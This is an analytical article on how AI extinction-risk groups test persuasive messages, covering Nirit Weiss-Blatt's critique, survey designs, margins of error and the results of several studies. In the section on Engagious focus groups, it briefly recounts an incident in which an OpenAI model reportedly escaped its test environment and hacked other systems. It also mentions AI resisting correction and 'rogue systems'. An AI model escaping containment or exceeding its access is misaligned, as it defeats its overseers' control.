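# Message testing by AI extinction-risk campaigners and the comparison with political campaigning

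## The 2023 criticism and the practices it describes

Message testing means showing different wordings or arguments to samples of people and measuring which ones change opinion or prompt action. Political campaigns, charities and advertisers have long relied on it. By 2023, it was also used by groups that warn of an existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In October of that year, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt attacked the practice in a two-part article, "The AI Panic Campaign". She argued that the groups were looking for the words that would most frighten the public, to win restrictive laws. The testing she criticized is much like the way political consultants choose slogans.

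Weiss-Blatt studies how people talk about new technologies. She wrote a book on the "techlash", the public turn against large technology companies, and was a research fellow at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism, according to her Freethink contributor profile, *Nirit Weiss-Blatt*. She publishes the newsletter AI Panic, which aims to track both "hype and panic" about AI, according to its Reletter directory listing, *AI PANIC*. She therefore objects to how the campaigners persuade as well as to what they believe.

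Two open letters changed the debate in the spring of 2023. On March 22, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they did not, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium, a legally enforced halt. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) attribute the fame of both letters to the people who signed them, which would mean that the names did more than tested wording to put extinction in the headlines. They also report that most of the early signatories whom researchers interviewed about the first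 letter did not expect the apocalypse it warned of.

### What the two posts claim

This account of the posts relies on Weiss-Blatt's later writing and on a summary from the time in the AI newsletter Ben's Bites, *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*. The summary warns that it follows her point of view and that some of its writers' own biases may have crept in.

They name two organisations. The Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group formed in 2023, wanted governments to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, wanted to reduce existential risk by making the public more aware of it.

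According to Ben's Bites' summary of the argument, the groups first survey people to find which narrative best convinces them that AI will cause human extinction. They then tailor the message by age, gender and politics. For example, "dangerous AI" did better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Next, the groups inflate the threat in the media until it feels urgent and close. Then they send governments policy proposals, such as a ban on training any AI system with more than a set amount of computing power. Weiss-Blatt wrote that they also sought surveillance and the criminalisation of AI research. Their next target was the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park at the start of November 2023, just over two weeks after part 2 appeared on October 15.

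The groups published surveys, so anyone can check whether they compared phrases by party. Whether they inflated the threat is harder to check, because it depends on how large the threat is, which no opinion survey can establish. The word "manipulate", which Ben's Bites uses in stating her charge, implies a judgement about motive. That would need separate evidence, since a group that tests its wording may believe every version it tests.

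The comparison to political consultants does not appear in the summary or in Weiss-Blatt's recaps of 2023 and 2024 for the technology blog Techdirt. In the recaps, she writes of a "well-oiled" machine, doomsday cults and an "influence operation". It is unclear whether the October posts themselves contain the comparison, so it is safer to treat it as a reader's description of her argument than as her own words.

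Retellings of that argument vary in whom they say she blamed. The podcast Keen On America presented her as blaming a campaign driven by "doomers" such as Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, rather than two small advocacy groups running surveys. The host questioned how far outsiders should trust her warnings but conceded that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd".

### How a campaign tests a message

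A political campaign usually starts by drafting several versions of its message. A campaign for a higher minimum wage might write one draft about fairness to workers, another about money spent in local shops, and a third about the price of groceries. The drafts support the same policy but differ in framing, which is the choice of what aspect of an issue to emphasize and what words to use. The campaign then recruits a sample of voters, often from an online panel, and adjusts it to resemble the electorate in age, sex, education and past vote. It also decides what to measure, such as support for the policy or willingness to sign a petition or give money.

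The cheaper way to measure a message's effect is the before-and-after design, in which researchers ask people a question, show them the message and ask the question again. The estimated effect is the average change in their answers. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-Risk in the News* used this design, asking participants to rate their concern about existential risk from AI from 0 to 10 before and after seeing a media item. Because each person's second answer is compared with their first, the design can detect small changes with a modest sample. Its weakness is that nobody knows what the second answer would have been without the message. People who are asked the same question again right after reading an alarming article can guess what the researcher hopes to see, and merely being asked twice can make them think harder about the subject.

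A randomised comparison avoids many of these problems. Researchers randomly assign people to see different messages, or to a control group that sees an unrelated message or none. This makes the groups alike on average in everything except what they saw, so the difference between the average answers in a message group and the control group estimates the message's effect. But people still answer inside a survey, giving their full attention to a text they might scroll past at home. An effect measured within minutes may also be gone in a week, so a careful campaign surveys the same people again later.

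Randomising requires a larger sample. If 1,000 people take part, half of them see a message, and support for a policy is near 50 percent, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 6 percentage points either way. A test of that size could not reliably detect a message that moves opinion by three points.

Campaigns then segment their audience, dividing it by age, sex, party or outlook and choosing a message for each part. To show that one phrase suits Republicans and another suits Democrats, a researcher has to compare the gap between the phrases among Republicans with the same gap among Democrats. With 1,000 people spread evenly over two phrases and two parties, the margin of error for that comparison is about 12 points, double the margin for comparing the phrases across the whole sample. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025)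 tested messages with a similar number of respondents, 1,063, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a study of how to mobilise the public on AI. A claim about which words work on which party deserves more caution than a claim about which words work overall, whether a campaigner is acting on it or a critic is quoting it.

Subgroup tests can lead to a single message for everyone. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. Engagious recommended the same narrative for all four audiences.

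Last, the campaign spends money promoting the winning message in advertisements, speeches and letters to supporters. The winning score usually overstates somewhat how well the message works. When a campaign picks the best of twenty drafts, that draft tends to have been both good and lucky, and a second test on fresh respondents will often give a lower score.

This procedure does not check whether a message is true, so accuracy depends on which drafts a campaigner chooses to test. The survey will look the same whether he is looking for the most effective wording of what he believes or testing anything that might work, in which case he may end up with a falsehood. The argument of *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to readers of the education company DeepLearning.AI, depends on this distinction. The letter expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, while disagreeing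 with them deeply, and objects to organisations that survey the public for "whatever messages will turn people against AI". It credits Weiss-Blatt's newsletter for pointing to one such survey. For the objection to succeed, a critic has to show that a group chose its claims, and not merely its words, for their effect.

### The Overton window

Campaigners test messages because they want politicians to be able to support policies that were too risky for them before. The range of policies a politician can safely support is usually called the Overton window, after Joseph Overton, who developed the idea in the 1990s at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. Overton arranged the possible policies on an issue along a line from least to most government control. The window is the part of the line that the public would accept at a given time, and a politician who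 supports a policy outside it risks losing office. On this view, politicians mostly follow the window, which moves when ideas in the wider society change.

Measuring the Overton window is different from trying to move it. A pollster who reports that a third of voters would accept a moratorium is measuring it, and may not want that figure to change, while a campaigner who wants half of them to accept one is trying to move it. A randomised message test does some of both. The control group's answers show where opinion stands, and the difference between those answers and the message group's estimates how far a given wording could shift it. This is not underhand in itself. Overton's own think tank existed to win acceptance for policies that did not yet have it, and anyone who argues for an unpopular law is doing the same.

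Weiss-Blatt writes in Techdirt's *2024* that the movement concerned with existential risk "didn't shift the Overton window; they shattered it." Her evidence is that its members became media stars and influenced Congress and the European Union. This evidence concerns journalists and lawmakers, whereas the Overton window depends on what the public will accept. She also reports in the same recap that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB-1047, an AI safety bill that such groups had supported, and that the incoming administration in Washington seemed less inclined to listen to them. Such early setbacks undercut her claim that the window had shattered.

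Polls give Weiss-Blatt's account limited support. She and her colleagues cite Monmouth University surveys in which the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44 percent in 2015 to 56 percent in 2023. Monmouth published the later figure in February 2023, before either open letter, so neither letter can have caused the rise. They also cite the Pew Research Center, which found 52 percent of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in August 2023, up from 38 percent the previous December. The timing of that rise fits her account better, but the question covers every worry about AI, from lost jobs to surveillance, and ChatGPT had been released only weeks before the earlier poll. By 2026 Weiss-Blatt was writing, in an issue of AI Panic that Reletter lists, that narratives of human extinction had "failed to resonate with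 the public". That is consistent with her 2023 account only if the campaigners won over editors and officials but not many voters, and in that case the survey-tested phrases mattered less than the 2023 posts imply.

### Panic as a product

Weiss-Blatt had begun the wider argument before the October posts, in *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, published in Techdirt in April 2023. There she sorted people who spread alarm about AI by what they gain from it. She uses "AI Panic Marketing" for alarm that helps to sell something else. Her example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose talk of frightening technology makes his company's products sound powerful. In "Panic-as-a-Business", the alarm itself is the product and a source of income. Her examples are Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has called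 for a shutdown of advanced AI development. She thinks Panic-as-a-Business is worse, since Altman at least has actual products to promote.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite part 2 of "The AI Panic Campaign" for this distinction. They apply Panic-as-a-Business to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. Its donors have paid for much of the work on existential risk. The groups that tested messages in 2023 sold no AI systems, so if either label fits them, it is Panic-as-a-Business. Both labels describe incentives and give little information about methods, since a company and a charity can run the same survey. A person who is paid to work for a cause may still believe in it.

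The same paper explains why she thinks the rhetoric does harm. It calls the reaction to AI a "technopanic", an intense public and political response to a new technology, and objects in particular to appeals to fear and the inflation of threats. The three writers grant that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue in a level-headed way. But they argue that frightened politicians write bad laws, and they cite nuclear power as a precedent, saying that fear of the bomb held back a source of cheap energy for decades. As a sign that politicians are responding, they count over 90 AI-related bills in American states by the middle of 2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024. Those totals include AI bills of every kind, so they don't show how many lawmakers acted out of a fear of extinction.

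In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she asks journalists who report a warning about AI to disclose who is giving it, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. She does not ask them to denounce those people. She also reports that the campaigners changed their language as the political mood turned against talk of extinction. They took up "national security" and "catastrophic dual-use", the latter a term for technology with both peaceful and destructive uses. In her view, the new terms are a way to bring back some of the same proposals.

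## What the groups tested and what they found

In early May 2023, Nik Samoylov, the founder of the Campaign for AI Safety, told supporters in the group's newsletter that he would spend the month testing messages. He wanted to produce a handbook for communicating existential risk from AI and calling for a moratorium, and was looking for narratives that "can convince people of the need of such moratorium". He had therefore settled on the policy before he tested arguments for it. Anyone could propose a narrative through an online form, and he planned to put the proposals to survey respondents.

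Samoylov also pointed readers to survey results about billboards and announced a trial radio advertisement on two stations in Cairns, in northern Australia. He judged the advertisement by asking subscribers whether it was any good. The only lesson he reported was that the script should mention AI several times, since some listeners tune in halfway through. By early June the campaign had put up new billboards in San Francisco, with wording and designs from a volunteer.

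Some sympathisers doubted that anyone should raise the subject with a mass audience. The supporter who reposted the May newsletter on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, said the question was settled. A reader objected that clumsy outreach could do significant harm to later efforts, but was "especially excited about narrative testing". These views are consistent because a campaign can use a survey to find out that a message backfires before the public hears it.

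### "Godlike AI" and its rivals

The campaign tested the phrase "God-like AI", which was already in the press. In April 2023 the Financial Times ran an article headed "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", which is listed in the EA Forum's *Public communication on AI safety*. The phrase did poorly when the campaign first tried it on survey respondents, especially with older people. The campaign then compared it with phrases of similar meaning and scored each on "agreeableness", apparently how readily people accept it, and on concern, or how much it worries them.

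The Campaign for AI Safety reported that no alternative term beat "godlike AI" on both worry and agreement. "Killer AI" and "uncontrollable AI" worried people more but drew less agreement. "Superintelligent AI species" and "AI that is smarter than us like we're smarter than 2-year-olds" drew more agreement but worried people less. Samoylov concluded that "godlike AI" was a decent working term, especially for younger audiences.

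That conclusion depends on judgement as well as measurement. There may also have been no phrase that beat "killer AI" on both worry and agreement, and the same goes for "superintelligent AI species". To choose among such phrases, a campaigner has to decide how much agreement to give up for more worry. Samoylov chose a phrase from the middle of the range. If he had wanted only to frighten people, as Weiss-Blatt's account suggests, "killer AI" would have been a better choice. But the test partly supports her account, because worry was one of the two things he was trying to produce.

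The phrases also make different claims. "Killer AI" implies that the system will kill, "uncontrollable AI" that people will fail to control it, and "godlike AI" that it will be extremely powerful. Respondents who rejected "killer AI" may have disliked the wording or disbelieved the prediction. The campaign was therefore choosing among claims to some extent, even if it thought it was looking for synonyms, and neither scale measured how accurate the phrases were.

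Samoylov gave no scores or sample size in the newsletter. This matters most for the smallest difference he reported, that "godlike" outperformed "God-like". If the change in spelling raised agreement from 50 to 53 percent, a researcher would need more than 4,000 people for each spelling to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

The reported split by party, that "dangerous AI" suits Republicans and "superintelligent AI" suits Democrats, is harder to trace. Ben's Bites took it from Weiss-Blatt's posts and gave neither a sample size nor the gap between the phrases. In his newsletter on "godlike AI", Samoylov described a difference by age and none by party. The campaign may well have compared Republicans with Democrats too, but the finding remains second-hand, without the numbers needed to tell whether it was more than chance.

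### Polls that tested no message

The Campaign for AI Safety also commissioned an ordinary opinion poll, in which respondents saw no persuasive messages. Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company, surveyed 1,481 people aged 16 and over by text message from August 9 to 11, 2023. Half the sample had to agree or disagree that AI "creates more problems than it solves", and the other half got the reverse statement, to guard against people's tendency to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. According to Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023), 57 percent thought that AI creates more problems than it solves, and 20 percent believed that it presents a risk of human extinction within two decades.

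With a sample of that size, the margin of error on the 20 percent is about two points either way. The question's wording is a bigger problem, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could truthfully answer that AI "presents a risk" of it. Respondents also answered this question after explaining in their own words why AI causes or solves problems, and 57 percent of them had just listed its faults, most often job losses, followed by the need for regulation and the potential for misuse.

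Samoylov used the poll to campaign for regulation, although it had not tested any messages. He said in the press release that one in five Australians "anticipates the risk of human extinction from AI", and that the government therefore had no time to delay regulation or a ban on dangerous AI. He did not mention the 80 percent who had answered no. Several Australian trade and news outlets covered the results. Roy Morgan asked 3,543 adults the same questions in October 2025, and the share who saw a risk of extinction had risen to 25 percent (*Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves*, 2025), a larger rise than sampling error would explain.

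The Campaign for AI Safety tracked opinion in the United States with a repeated survey. After the second wave, on August 27 and 28, 2023, it told supporters that perceptions of existential risk had held steady (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). More Americans seemed to agree that advanced AI would resist correction and that artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most kinds of work) would arrive soon.

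### The Observatory's tests of news items

The Existential Risk Observatory tested existing articles and videos by journalists and YouTubers rather than drafting slogans. Alexia Georgiadis ran its first study in December 2022, with ten surveys of 50 people each. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, she recruited American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants. Participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the probability that AI would do so. Then they read or watched one item, such as a Vox article or a CNN report about Stephen Hawking's warnings, and answered again.

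Participants' average estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. On the ranking question, Georgiadis counted a person as more aware if AI moved up their list or appeared on it for the first time. By that measure, 26 to 64 percent of participants became more aware, depending on the item, and the average was 40 percent.

The count exaggerates the effect because she recorded every rise as a success and every fall as no effect. If 30 people in 100 reordered their lists for no particular reason, half moving AI up and half moving it down, she would have counted 15 percent as more aware, though there was no net change. A reader on the forum raised this problem, and the Observatory answered that the full paper also examines average changes. The rise from 13.5 to 20.3 percent does not have this flaw, because it also reflects falls in people's estimates.

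Georgiadis also looked for demographic differences. Women's estimates rose more than men's, and estimates rose more among people with a bachelor's degree than among people with other levels of education. Videos had more effect than articles. Weiss-Blatt was right that the groups broke down their results by gender, but the Observatory's summary does not recommend a separate message for women. Some of its other findings have no obvious use to a propagandist. For example, participants who had become more worried were no more supportive of military involvement in AI.

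In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new items and 350 Americans, again 50 to an item, and added the question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10. The items included an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for a shutdown of AI development, and another in Time that Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, wrote with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The Existential Risk Observatory reported these changes:

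| Media item | Share who became more aware | Rise in average estimate of extinction from AI | Rise in average concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy | not stated | about 4 points | 1.3 |
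| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory also reported that the director's own article ranked near the bottom on the probability of extinction. Its main conclusion was that items from trusted outlets work better. Among participants who saw an item from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time, more than 80 percent had some trust in that outlet, compared with 55 and 62 percent for the two Fox News items.

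### What surveys of 50 people can show

Most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. When about half of 50 people give some answer, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 14 points either way. For the difference between two such groups, it is about 20 points, so the 4-point gap between The Economist and CNN could easily be chance. The 22-point gap between The Economist and Fox News just exceeds the margin for that pair, which is about 19 points. But seven items make 21 possible pairs, and the widest of 21 gaps would need to be about 29 points to be convincing.

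An average from so few people can also hide large changes by only a few of them. The Fox News video raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by about 8 points, while the median, the answer of the person in the middle, moved little. The average would rise by 8 points if, for example, 5 people out of 50 went from 10 to 90 percent and the other 45 did not change their answers. To explain the pattern, the Observatory suggested that a few viewers who trusted Fox News might have changed their minds a great deal.

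The makeup of the panel also weakens the finding about trust. A commenter on the Observatory's first two studies warned that Prolific's participants are "quite liberal and quite educated", and that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Such people tend to distrust Fox News. A sample with more conservatives might have ranked the outlets differently, so a campaigner who dropped Fox News because of this finding could lose the outlet best placed to reach half the country.

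A test of whole news items also can't show which part of an item caused its effect. After the first study, one reader attributed the CNN video's strong result to Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had no remarkable effect, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, a smooth speaker. The Observatory found that longer articles tended to raise awareness more, but there were exceptions, such as a Washington Post article that had much less effect than a Salon article of similar length. To learn whether Hawking, Barrat or the length mattered, a researcher would have to vary one and hold the others constant, as a campaign does when it tests two drafts of the same leaflet.

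The evidence for the overall rise is much stronger than the evidence for differences between items. The rise appeared for every item in April 2023, and chance alone is a poor explanation for it across 350 people. Its cause is less clear because the before-and-after design had no comparison group. If another group had watched a report about pandemics and then put AI higher on their lists, the Observatory would have known that the procedure itself caused some of the rise.

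The Observatory acknowledged that it had measured only short-term effects, relied on self-reports, and, in the second study, surveyed only English-speaking residents of the United States. It did not list the lack of a comparison group among these limits. In the first study, it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but it did not follow up with its own participants to check.

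### Support for a pause

A companion post covered participants' views on policy before and after they saw the same seven items. The Existential Risk Observatory asked whether AI laboratories should pause the training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months, and whether the government should impose a moratorium if they did not. Support for a voluntary pause rose from 24 to 39 percent, and support for a government moratorium rose from 22 to 35 percent. The post reports 300 participants, although seven items at 50 people each would make 350.

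These are large shifts for a single article or video, and they are more useful to a campaign than changes in people's estimates of extinction risk. Most people still did not answer "yes". The Observatory wrote that a majority thought development should be "halted or considered for a pause", which is true only if "maybe" counts as support. With those answers included, support for a voluntary pause rose from 61 to 73 percent.

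Participants also rated how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a temporary pause. The average rose by 1.5 points out of 10 after the CNN interview and after Yudkowsky's article, and by 0.1 and 0.3 points after the Fox News items. The question measured turnout, so an opponent who became determined to vote against the pause would also have raised the score.

When the same commenter asked whether 300 people were enough, the Observatory replied that a small sample is enough to detect a large change, such as one from 5 to 50 percent, and that only small changes need large samples. That is correct about sampling error, but the test also lacked a comparison group, which a larger sample would not have provided.

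### Awareness from 2022 to 2026

The Observatory's longest series uses only the answers people gave before they saw a message, or in surveys without one. Respondents list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The Observatory counts them as aware if they mention AI, "robots" or "computers", but not if they write only "technology". Because the question does not mention AI, it measures what is on people's minds more fairly than asking them directly whether AI might kill everyone.

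US public awareness of existential risk from AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 34 percent in 2026, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The margins of error below assume 300 people in each wave, the figure the Observatory gives for the series.

| Wave | Share naming AI | Rise since previous wave | Margin of error on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
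| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 5 points | 4.7 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 3 points | 5.5 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 9 points | 6.3 points |
| 2026, after the summer | 34% | 10 points | 7.2 points |

The sample sizes are slightly uncertain. Both early waves seem to have included 350 Americans, in seven surveys of 50. In 2026 the Observatory reused much of its text from the previous December, including the phrase "the four surveys we ran" above a list of five, so the figure of 300 may also be left over from the earlier text. These uncertainties would not change the margins much.

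The first rise, from 6.9 to 12.3 percent, was a growth of 78 percent. The Observatory's 2023 report called it "a growth of 178 percent", but 178 percent is the later figure as a percentage of the earlier one. The rise was 5.4 percentage points, barely more than the margin of error, and the Observatory thought news coverage of ChatGPT might explain it.

The increase over the whole period is far too large to be chance. The panel leans liberal and educated, which makes 34 percent a doubtful estimate for the American public. This lean distorts the trend less, provided the mix of people on Prolific has not changed much in four years. The Observatory also claimed in 2026 that awareness was growing faster, but called this more speculative. If the last two waves were ten months apart, awareness grew by about 1 point a month between them, compared with 0.45 points a month over the previous twenty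 months. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.9 points a month, so the growth may have been steady since 2024.

When Otto Barten published the December 2025 wave, he called the method rough and noted that some participants contradicted themselves or did not take the questions seriously. He did not think the 24 percent figure was very meaningful by itself, and he thought a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. When the figure reached 34 percent, the Observatory suggested that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue systems had raised it, and did not attribute the increase to message wording.

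## Choosing the words and choosing the subject

A group can use a survey to learn which wording makes its belief clear or which of its beliefs to voice. The 2023 dispute blurred these two uses. According to Ben's Bites, Weiss-Blatt objected that the groups "test narratives and target messaging", which covers both, and the Campaign for AI Safety's test of "godlike AI" included both synonyms and rival claims. The difference matters more for the 2025 and 2026 tests, in which researchers compared extinction with other harms, such as unemployment.

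FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is a wording guide for people who already worry that AI harms marginalised communities. It keeps to that subject and advises them to stress that humans design AI systems and supply their data, so that audiences can see how bias arises.

Suppose a group fears extinction above all, finds that job losses test better, and fills its leaflets with job losses. Even if every sentence is true, the leaflets would mislead readers, who tend to assume that campaigners lead with what worries them most. Readers would also misjudge what the group wants. A group that mainly feared unemployment might settle for retraining and better benefits, but this one would go on to demand a moratorium, because neither measure makes extinction less likely. People dislike political consultants for much the same reason. They suspect that candidates talk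 about whatever polls well and care about something else. They have less reason to resent a consultant who finds a plainer word for the candidate's real policy.

### Which subjects move people

Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages on different subjects in a survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI; the think tank Centre for Future Generations; and Blue State, an agency that handled online campaigning for Barack Obama in 2008. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the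 respondent picked the most and least compelling.

Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. The paper's abstract says existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. A message's theme also mattered more than its style. If that is right, a campaign gains more by changing its subject than by polishing its words, so campaigners face a strong temptation to change it.

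Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so a clear gap between two of them is unlikely to be due to chance. The survey's weakness is its questions, since a respondent who found all four messages alarming still had to call one of them the least compelling. It also had no control group, so it could not measure whether any message changed anyone's mind. Each theme was represented by only three messages, and mental health scored badly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. In focus groups, people who cared about their jobs rarely saw them as a political matter and instead thought it was up to them to retrain.

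Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, came closer to measuring action. Its preregistered trial of March 2026, *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. (Preregistered means that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting the data.) More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. These are points on a scale, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act, or that extinction is a seventh as effective a subject as the environment.

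Social Change Lab had sought funding for the work on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, and had planned eight groups of participants in each country. If the trial kept to eight, each group had about 430 people, and the share signing the petition would have to differ by about 6 percentage points between two groups for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. The order of harms in the middle of the index is therefore less certain than the gap between the top and bottom.

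The issues that alarm people may also differ from those that get them to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but environmental harms ranked first for willingness to act.

The American and British results agree about extinction, but they give weaker support to leading with jobs. An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang also gives weaker support to that approach. They gave people forecasts that AI would transform the economy as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made respondents slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

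### The claim that extinction messages have failed

Some advocates focused on nearer-term harms say that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, and they credit the figures to the Seismic Foundation. The comparison is doubtful because Trippenbach and colleagues describe one round of Seismic fieldwork, in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries. One round cannot show a change over two years, so the 67 percent presumably comes from another survey, which may have asked a different question in different places. The same paper, two of whose four writers work for Seismic, describes concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60 percent and cites the June 2025 survey in support. Unless both figures come from the same question put to similar people, they are not evidence of a decline. The Existential Risk Observatory,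 which asked the same question each time, found that awareness of the risk rose over those years.

A message that ranks last can still have an effect. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI. Stories of future catastrophe raised concern, though present dangers worried people more, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. SciTechDaily reported that the stories did not distract participants from present harms. A group can therefore mention extinction without drawing attention away from bias or lost jobs, which removes one reason for leaving it out.

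In a pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79 percent of participants said they had become more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. This is much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because asking people whether the material has made them more concerned encourages them to say yes.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many viewers agreed, let alone how many were willing to act. But Fortune (2026) points out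 that when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave his warning in May 2023, there was no public backlash against AI for it to build on. A survey of unsigned messages cannot measure how much a well-placed speaker adds to a message, and its ranking of messages may not hold if the public mood changes.

### Opening with nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved all of them to act, but that much of the population may be unable to respond the same way. In their view, people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research in other fields, not from direct experiments on AI.

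Their plan is to build public pressure over nearer harms and use it to win laws that also cover distant ones. For example, anger about a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which regulators could later apply to catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that politicians might stop at parental controls. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that environmental campaigners have done something similar by tying traffic pollution to long-term risk. The parallel is imperfect, because one law can cut both exhaust fumes and carbon dioxide, which come from the same engines, while a law that protects jobs won't necessarily make an AI system easier to control.

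Beyond the choice of subject, they advise campaigners to use the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. They say this habit leads people to think deaths like that of Adam Raine, a minor whose suicide led to a lawsuit, are more common than they may be. Yet they recommend such stories "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows this advice relies on the audience to make that mistake. He could tell the same true story and say how rare such deaths are, but it would then probably do less for his cause.

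Engagious also recommended starting with present harms, but its narrative goes on to distant ones. The speaker begins with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then describes the "Hugging Face" incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. The speaker then warns of catastrophe, including the threat to humans from AI itself, and ends with proposals for regulation. Engagious did not say who commissioned the work or how many people took part.

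Engagious ran its first round of focus groups on July 28 and 29, 2026. The script for that round based the case for worrying about catastrophe on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious used the Hugging Face incident instead and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". It also made other changes to the script, including adding an admission that the risk sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not account for the whole effect.

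Participants in the first round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A client who cared only about passing those policies could have left catastrophe out of the message, but Engagious kept it in, where listeners could hear the claim and reject it. But the firm chose some other claims by their scores. It replaced the argument that AI is making people dumber, which users did not believe of themselves, with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better.

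In an issue of AI Panic listed on Reletter, Weiss-Blatt reads the Social Change Lab trial as a sign of "an important shift in AI doomers' messaging" after years of failure with the extinction message. The trial is weak evidence of such a shift, because Social Change Lab studies how movements start, grow and succeed, according to its article in Waging Nonviolence (2025), and the failed message was not its own. Weiss-Blatt's view of the trial's purpose has better support. In its proposal on Manifund, the organisation promised findings that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately" and offered to advise at least two major advocacy groups on messaging and strategy. It evidently expected campaigners to want a subject that worked better. Their later statements would show whether they adopted one.

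*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, which also responds to the trial, suggests checking whether a group holds a consistent position or promotes "whatever concerns they think will sway the public at a given moment". This check is useful because outsiders can apply it, by comparing what a group tells voters with what it tells donors, and what it said before a survey with what it said after.

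### Stating the fear plainly

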